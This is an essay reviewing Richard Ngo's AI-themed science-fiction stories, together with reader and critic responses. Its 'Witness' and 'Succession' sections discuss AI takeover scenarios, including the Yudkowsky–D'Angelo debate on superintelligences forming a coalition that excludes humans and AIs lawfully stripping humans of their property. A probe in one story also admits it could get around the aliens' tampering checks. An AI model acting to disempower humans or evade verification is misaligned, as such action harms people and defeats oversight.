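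On the next attempt, the lawyer sees a flash of a woman in a red dress and hears a whisper telling him not to trust these people or tell them the truth. He keeps this to himself and agrees to help, since they have total power over him. A robot tutor takes him back through first-year property law. The next day a woman called Felicity asks him about cases that law school never covered, such as whether taking one of his spare bodies would be theft or kidnapping if his mind could occupy only one body at a time. He says theft, by analogy with a brain-dead person, then adds that it would be more like kidnapping if he had to switch bodies regularly. Another copy of him gets questions about contracts, such as whether a surviving copy must honour a dead man's agreements.

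When the copy answering questions about contracts asks what happens next, Felicity lets slip that she thinks the testimony is 90% done, with about 5,000 sessions to go. That would mean her team has already run about 45,000. At a day each, those sessions add up to about 123 years of experience for the man's copies, or nearly 250 years in total if each session also needs a copy of Felicity.

In his anger he mentions the woman in red. Felicity's team realises that someone, probably the other side, tampered with the witness before he branched into copies, so none of his testimony is safe to use. The lawyer then wakes in a burning house. He climbs out, and a man beats him with a baseball bat for wasting centuries of their computing time. The attacker is Travis, a later version of the lawyer who has changed so much since his own revival that he has forgotten what he used to be like.

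Travis then tells a fresh copy the truth about the tampering, at the risk of getting the new testimony thrown out as well. The lawyer can't check the story, but he helps because the exhaustion in Travis's eyes looks human.

Strict rules forbid Travis's side from altering the lawyer's senses, reading his brain or even analysing his facial expressions. But Travis can still delete him and start again until he cooperates, so the rules do more to protect his testimony than to protect him. Later, the lawyer watches footage of the beating and still supports Travis, reasoning that Travis believed he was hurting only himself. The victim had no idea who was attacking him and begged him to stop. Travis, who has a deadline and a cause, treats his copies as disposable, whereas the hero of "The Gentle Romance" worries about whether his copies fear being shut down.

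### Why the treaty wears out

The trial is about whether AIs broke the treaty when they stole from human territory. If the humans lose, AIs will be free to take everything else humans still own. The judges are AIs known for being scrupulously fair, by some alien definition of fairness. They need witnesses like the lawyer because the treaty uses old human concepts, and he is much closer to the people who wrote it than anyone now alive. Judges today have a similar argument about whether to read a constitution as its first readers would have.

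This method can recover what a word used to mean, but only if people had settled on a meaning. The lawyer is sure that the thefts count as theft, but he has no idea how to answer most of Felicity's questions, so he guesses. Fifty thousand guesses might show which way he leans, but not that the people who signed the treaty had a view about spare bodies. New technology keeps producing such cases, and humanity loses a little in each one. A fair court could therefore take nearly everything from people without the AIs ever breaking the law.

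The humans also have trouble finding a good advocate. Travis is far from the best lawyer available, but he is the best who is still human enough that humanity doesn't have to monitor him constantly. Someone who had upgraded further might argue better, but the humans would have to worry about whose side he was on.

"The Witness" reminded one LessWrong reader of a Twitter debate between Adam D'Angelo, a Quora co-founder and OpenAI board member, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. D'Angelo asked for the best arguments against a future in which many powerful AIs balance one another and the law still works. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences could verify one another's commitments or build systems they all trust. He said they would balance power among themselves in "a natural coalition that excludes mammals".

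D'Angelo compared the AIs to prosecutors and defenders, who share a jargon and deal with one another more often than with any client, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers can't casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought that AIs wouldn't want to, and Yudkowsky said that building even one AI with such values is the alignment problem. Without such an AI, the coalition might kill people to stop them building rival AIs, or boil the oceans to cool its computers. D'Angelo said he might kill an ant in his house but wouldn't waste time on all the ants outside, though this comparison is reassuring only while the AIs have no use for the land outside.

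Ngo's story gives each man part of what he expected. The court functions and the humans are alive, but AIs judge the case and nobody could force them to respect the treaty if they stopped caring about it. Ngo doesn't explain why they still do. Perhaps the AI factions have treaties with each other, and a faction seen breaking any treaty would lose the others' trust. In that case, humans are safe only as long as cheating them would have that effect.

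### A probe that meets its equals

The narrator of "Succession" is on the winning side: it is a probe that a posthuman civilisation has launched at another galaxy. After burning its fuel to slow down, it weighs a few hundred kilograms. It lands on a rocky planet, spends half a century copying itself and builds a telescope to receive a more intelligent version of its own mind from home. The new mind takes the planets apart, then mines the star and turns the energy into antimatter to fuel more probes.

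*The Gentle Romance Book Review*, on the blog Simply Thought, praises the realistic engineering here and says the numbers add up. For example, the narrator says that sending a probe slower by 0.0001 of the speed of light would halve the energy needed for launch but delay its arrival by millennia. Ngo gives 50 million light years as a typical jump and 0.9999 of light speed as a typical speed. At that speed the trip takes about 50,005,000 years, and at 0.9998 it takes about 50,010,000, so the delay is about 5,000 years, which matches the narrator's claim.

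The energy saving is less exact. The slower launch takes about 30% less energy per kilogram, and the probe also needs less fuel to stop, which makes it lighter to launch. With a perfect engine, whose exhaust leaves at the speed of light, the fuel load would also fall by about 30%, so the total energy would fall by about half (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). But the narrator's engine is inefficient. It needs half a billion kilograms of antimatter, while a perfect engine would need only about 140 kilograms of fuel to stop each kilogram of probe. A slower trip would save an inefficient engine much more fuel, so the true energy saving should be well over half.

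LessWrong readers found other problems. Ngo originally had the probe slow down with a slingshot around the black hole at the galaxy's centre. One reader pointed out that this would change its direction but not its speed relative to the black hole. Ngo changed the slingshot to a powered flyby, in which the probe fires its engines close to the black hole, where the same fuel has more effect. Another reader asked why the probe doesn't just carry its software, given how much data fits in a gram of DNA. Ngo calculated that delivering one extra gram would take 100 million kilograms of antimatter, because each kilogram needs a billion kilograms of fuel and only one probe in 100 arrives. He still thought the telescope was probably a mistake, until someone suggested that it could receive strategies discovered after the launch. He adopted this as the official explanation.

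The probe wants whatever its makers designed its current version to want. At first it wants to expand. When it detects a message from aliens, it installs an upgrade and feels its motives shift towards preparing for their arrival. It accepts its new goals without hesitation, whereas the man in "The Gentle Romance" spends weeks deciding whether to get an implant. The probe considers itself posthuman and works for a posthuman civilisation, and nobody like a present-day human appears in the story.

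The aliens have good reason to be suspicious, because their probe will have to think on computers that the narrator built. They send designs they have studied thoroughly enough to spot almost any tampering. The narrator admits that it could get around these precautions with more time, but the aliens have planned for that, and it follows the designs exactly. Each side gets half the computing power. They agree on a border, rule out the parts of each other's cultures they find most abhorrent and look for small changes that would bring their values closer. They also study what civilisations might exist in other universes, hoping to make "acausal" deals, in which each party works out what the other would agree to without any contact.

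Cooperation works here because both sides can check for cheating and have something to offer. The humans in "The Witness" have little ability to check and little to offer. The shared computers also closely resemble the mutually trusted systems that Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to build, so the happiest negotiation in Ngo's fiction fits Yudkowsky's warning quite well.

One reader thought the story was about two paperclip maximisers colliding, a reference to the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. This reader saw only expansion for its own sake and would rather look at stars that nobody had mined. Someone answered that a universe without life is a waste, and that you have to exist to enjoy the view. Another argued that somebody worse may take whatever you leave alone. The first reader replied that you could take just enough to stop them. A different reader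 noticed that the probe computes constantly but never runs an experiment. Ngo said this was partly deliberate, because he assumed the engineering was nearly finished, and partly a blind spot.

As the colony grows, newer minds take over the probe's work. The probe adds social skills and "a proper personality", tells its story to the colonists and becomes a celebrity, but it spends most of its time playing colonisation games. "Tinker", which the Simply Thought reviewer enjoyed for the same reasons, is set much closer to the present. Its AI develops computer chips based on proteins and carbon nanotubes.

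### The grasshopper asks again

In Aesop's fable, a grasshopper sings all summer and then begs for food from the ants, who have been storing grain. Ngo's "The Ants and the Grasshopper" retells the fable repeatedly, changing what one side says or does. In the first version, the ants turn away in disgust. In the next, they are sympathetic but refuse because feeding the idle would create bad incentives, and they feel rather proud of being clever enough to see this.

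Then Ngo makes the grasshopper blameless. A flood has washed away its food, and the ants feed it generously. Word spreads, hundreds of others arrive with sad stories, and the ants can't feed them all. So they try to help only those who can prove bad luck. Cheats get better at faking proof and the paperwork grows, until other creatures pool their food in big storehouses that can handle the paperwork. Several storehouses fail in the same year, and the ants nearly starve while covering the losses. They bring in inspections and taxes, and end up so busy running the system that they stop growing food.

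The ants avoid all this by refusing to help, on the grounds that nobody should have so much power. They are quietly pleased to have a respectable reason for keeping their grain. But one ant whispers to the grasshopper, offering to bring it food at dusk. "We can preserve the law and still forgive the deviation," it says. The ant can do this because it is dealing with one grasshopper rather than setting a policy. If every ant did the same, word would presumably spread again.

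Refusing can be dangerous too. In another version, the starving grasshoppers turn into locusts and destroy the colony. Ants who know about locusts kill the grasshopper at once, losing a dozen of their own, and feed it to their queen.

The last versions take place in space. The grasshopper is the last remnant of the humans who chose individual freedom, and the ants are machines racing to colonise every galaxy they can reach, though they don't yet know what they will use the galaxies for. Helping the grasshopper would go against the ants' nature, so it offers a trade. It gives up its energy reserves, which the ants can harvest slightly faster with its cooperation, and lets them strip its mind for any useful shortcuts. In return, they store a compressed copy of it and agree to run it again when the expansion ends. The deal relies on timeless decision theory, which holds that an agent should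 choose as if its choice also determined every accurate prediction of that choice. This can give the agent a reason to keep a promise even after it has received what it wanted in return.

The grasshopper gets a fragment of a fragment of a supercomputer, roughly in proportion to its tiny contribution. The story ends while the grasshopper is still "waiting for summer", so the reader never learns whether the ants keep their word. One reader of "Succession" treats the two stories as companions, because the probe story shows the expansion and the fable gives more of an idea of what the resources are for.

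In LessWrong's annual review, where members reassess older posts, one reviewer valued the fable for showing the gap between working out a rule in the abstract and feeling what it is like to follow it, and thought it did so without heavy-handed clichés. Another was moved and gave it a substantial vote, but complained that Ngo had shifted the whispered offer earlier. This reviewer wanted it back after the storehouses and taxes, where it shows that an individual can still be kind inside a monstrous system. Ngo thought about this on and off for several years, then agreed and moved it back.

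### When people have the power

The narrator of "Notes from a Prompt Factory" sits in a basement office and bullies AIs into working harder. The title and the opening, "I am a spiteful man", echo Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. He has to bully the AIs live, because they respond badly to recordings. He makes slow ones punish themselves and plays videos of their suffering on a wall. He rarely punishes any of them for more than an hour, because longer punishment would damage their skills.

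One day AI number 457 asks whether he is all right. It thinks he may be depressed, suggests he might do better with more friends, and says the AIs all want to help him. The assistant in "The Gentle Romance" makes a similar offer to another lonely man, who eventually accepts it. The man in this story can't bear to be pitied, so he sends 457 to the punishment wall with no end time. Months later it is still there, and he gives it short breaks only to keep it coherent enough to suffer.

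The narrator's cruelty doesn't improve his results. He punishes his AIs far more than anyone else does and gets below-average output, while Simon, a former priest who gives his AIs sermons, regularly tops the productivity rankings. When the narrator's colleagues protest, the supervisor tells him to treat his AIs better but does nothing more. The narrator suspects he is protected because he knows the head of the firm's largest customer. The firm has a financial reason to stop him, but nobody does, and 457 has no treaty or court to turn to.

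One reader was reminded of the overseers in Frederick Douglass's account of slavery, and of his argument that slavery also brutalised the people who held power. The reader worried that absolute power over AIs could do the same to their users, even if the AIs feel nothing. Others debated whether the narrator is chasing status or hates himself. One suspected that the AIs are copies of him. He does see his own expressions in their faces, but that might only reflect his self-absorption. Another reader regretted reading the story, and Ngo added a content warning.

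### The new stories and the reviews

All three stories Ngo wrote for the collection center on something that people can't fully see. In "Lentando", according to the publisher's blurb, the heroine's deleted copies hold pieces of a secret big enough to upset the world order. Ngo calls her a "zero-knowledge" consultant in *Book Announcement*. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else, and a copy who reports an answer and is then deleted could do much the same. The traders in "The Biggest Short" deal in reputations. "Kuhn's Ladder", which features unexplained glitches, probably takes its name from Thomas Kuhn, the historian who argued that scientific revolutions begin with results that the accepted theory can't explain.

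The publisher advertises the book with praise from the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, and a bookseller's page advertises it with praise from the novelist Hannu Rajaniemi, who calls Ngo kind "even at his cruelest". Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, was just as enthusiastic in *Rewarding sci-fi book*, a short item in the Recomendo newsletter. The collection reminded him of the classic anthologies he grew up with, and he found more insights per page in it than in any book he had read for a long while, though he didn't name any of them.

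The Simply Thought reviewer, who had a free advance copy, gave the book four out of five. The reviewer compared Ngo to Arthur C. Clarke for his realistic possibilities and lack of humour, but found the opening story, "From the Archives", slow and confusing, with much effort spent on a world that soon ends. The reviewer also found "Trojan Sky" slow and alien, but recommends the book to people outside AI who want to know what insiders expect. However, the reviewer already expected minds to split and merge by the million, which must have made the stories easier to follow.

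Deane Barker, who quotes Kelly's recommendation in his review, gave up about three-quarters of the way through. He complained that the stories start in the middle, end vaguely and tell readers as little as possible. The explanation in "The Witness" does come only in the last few pages, so the reader shares the lawyer's confusion. Someone who doesn't already know about uploads and copies may not get that far. Barker blamed himself more than Ngo and said he felt dumb. He thought he might have understood one story, about a worker who abuses his AI agents, though he wasn't sure it had a larger point.
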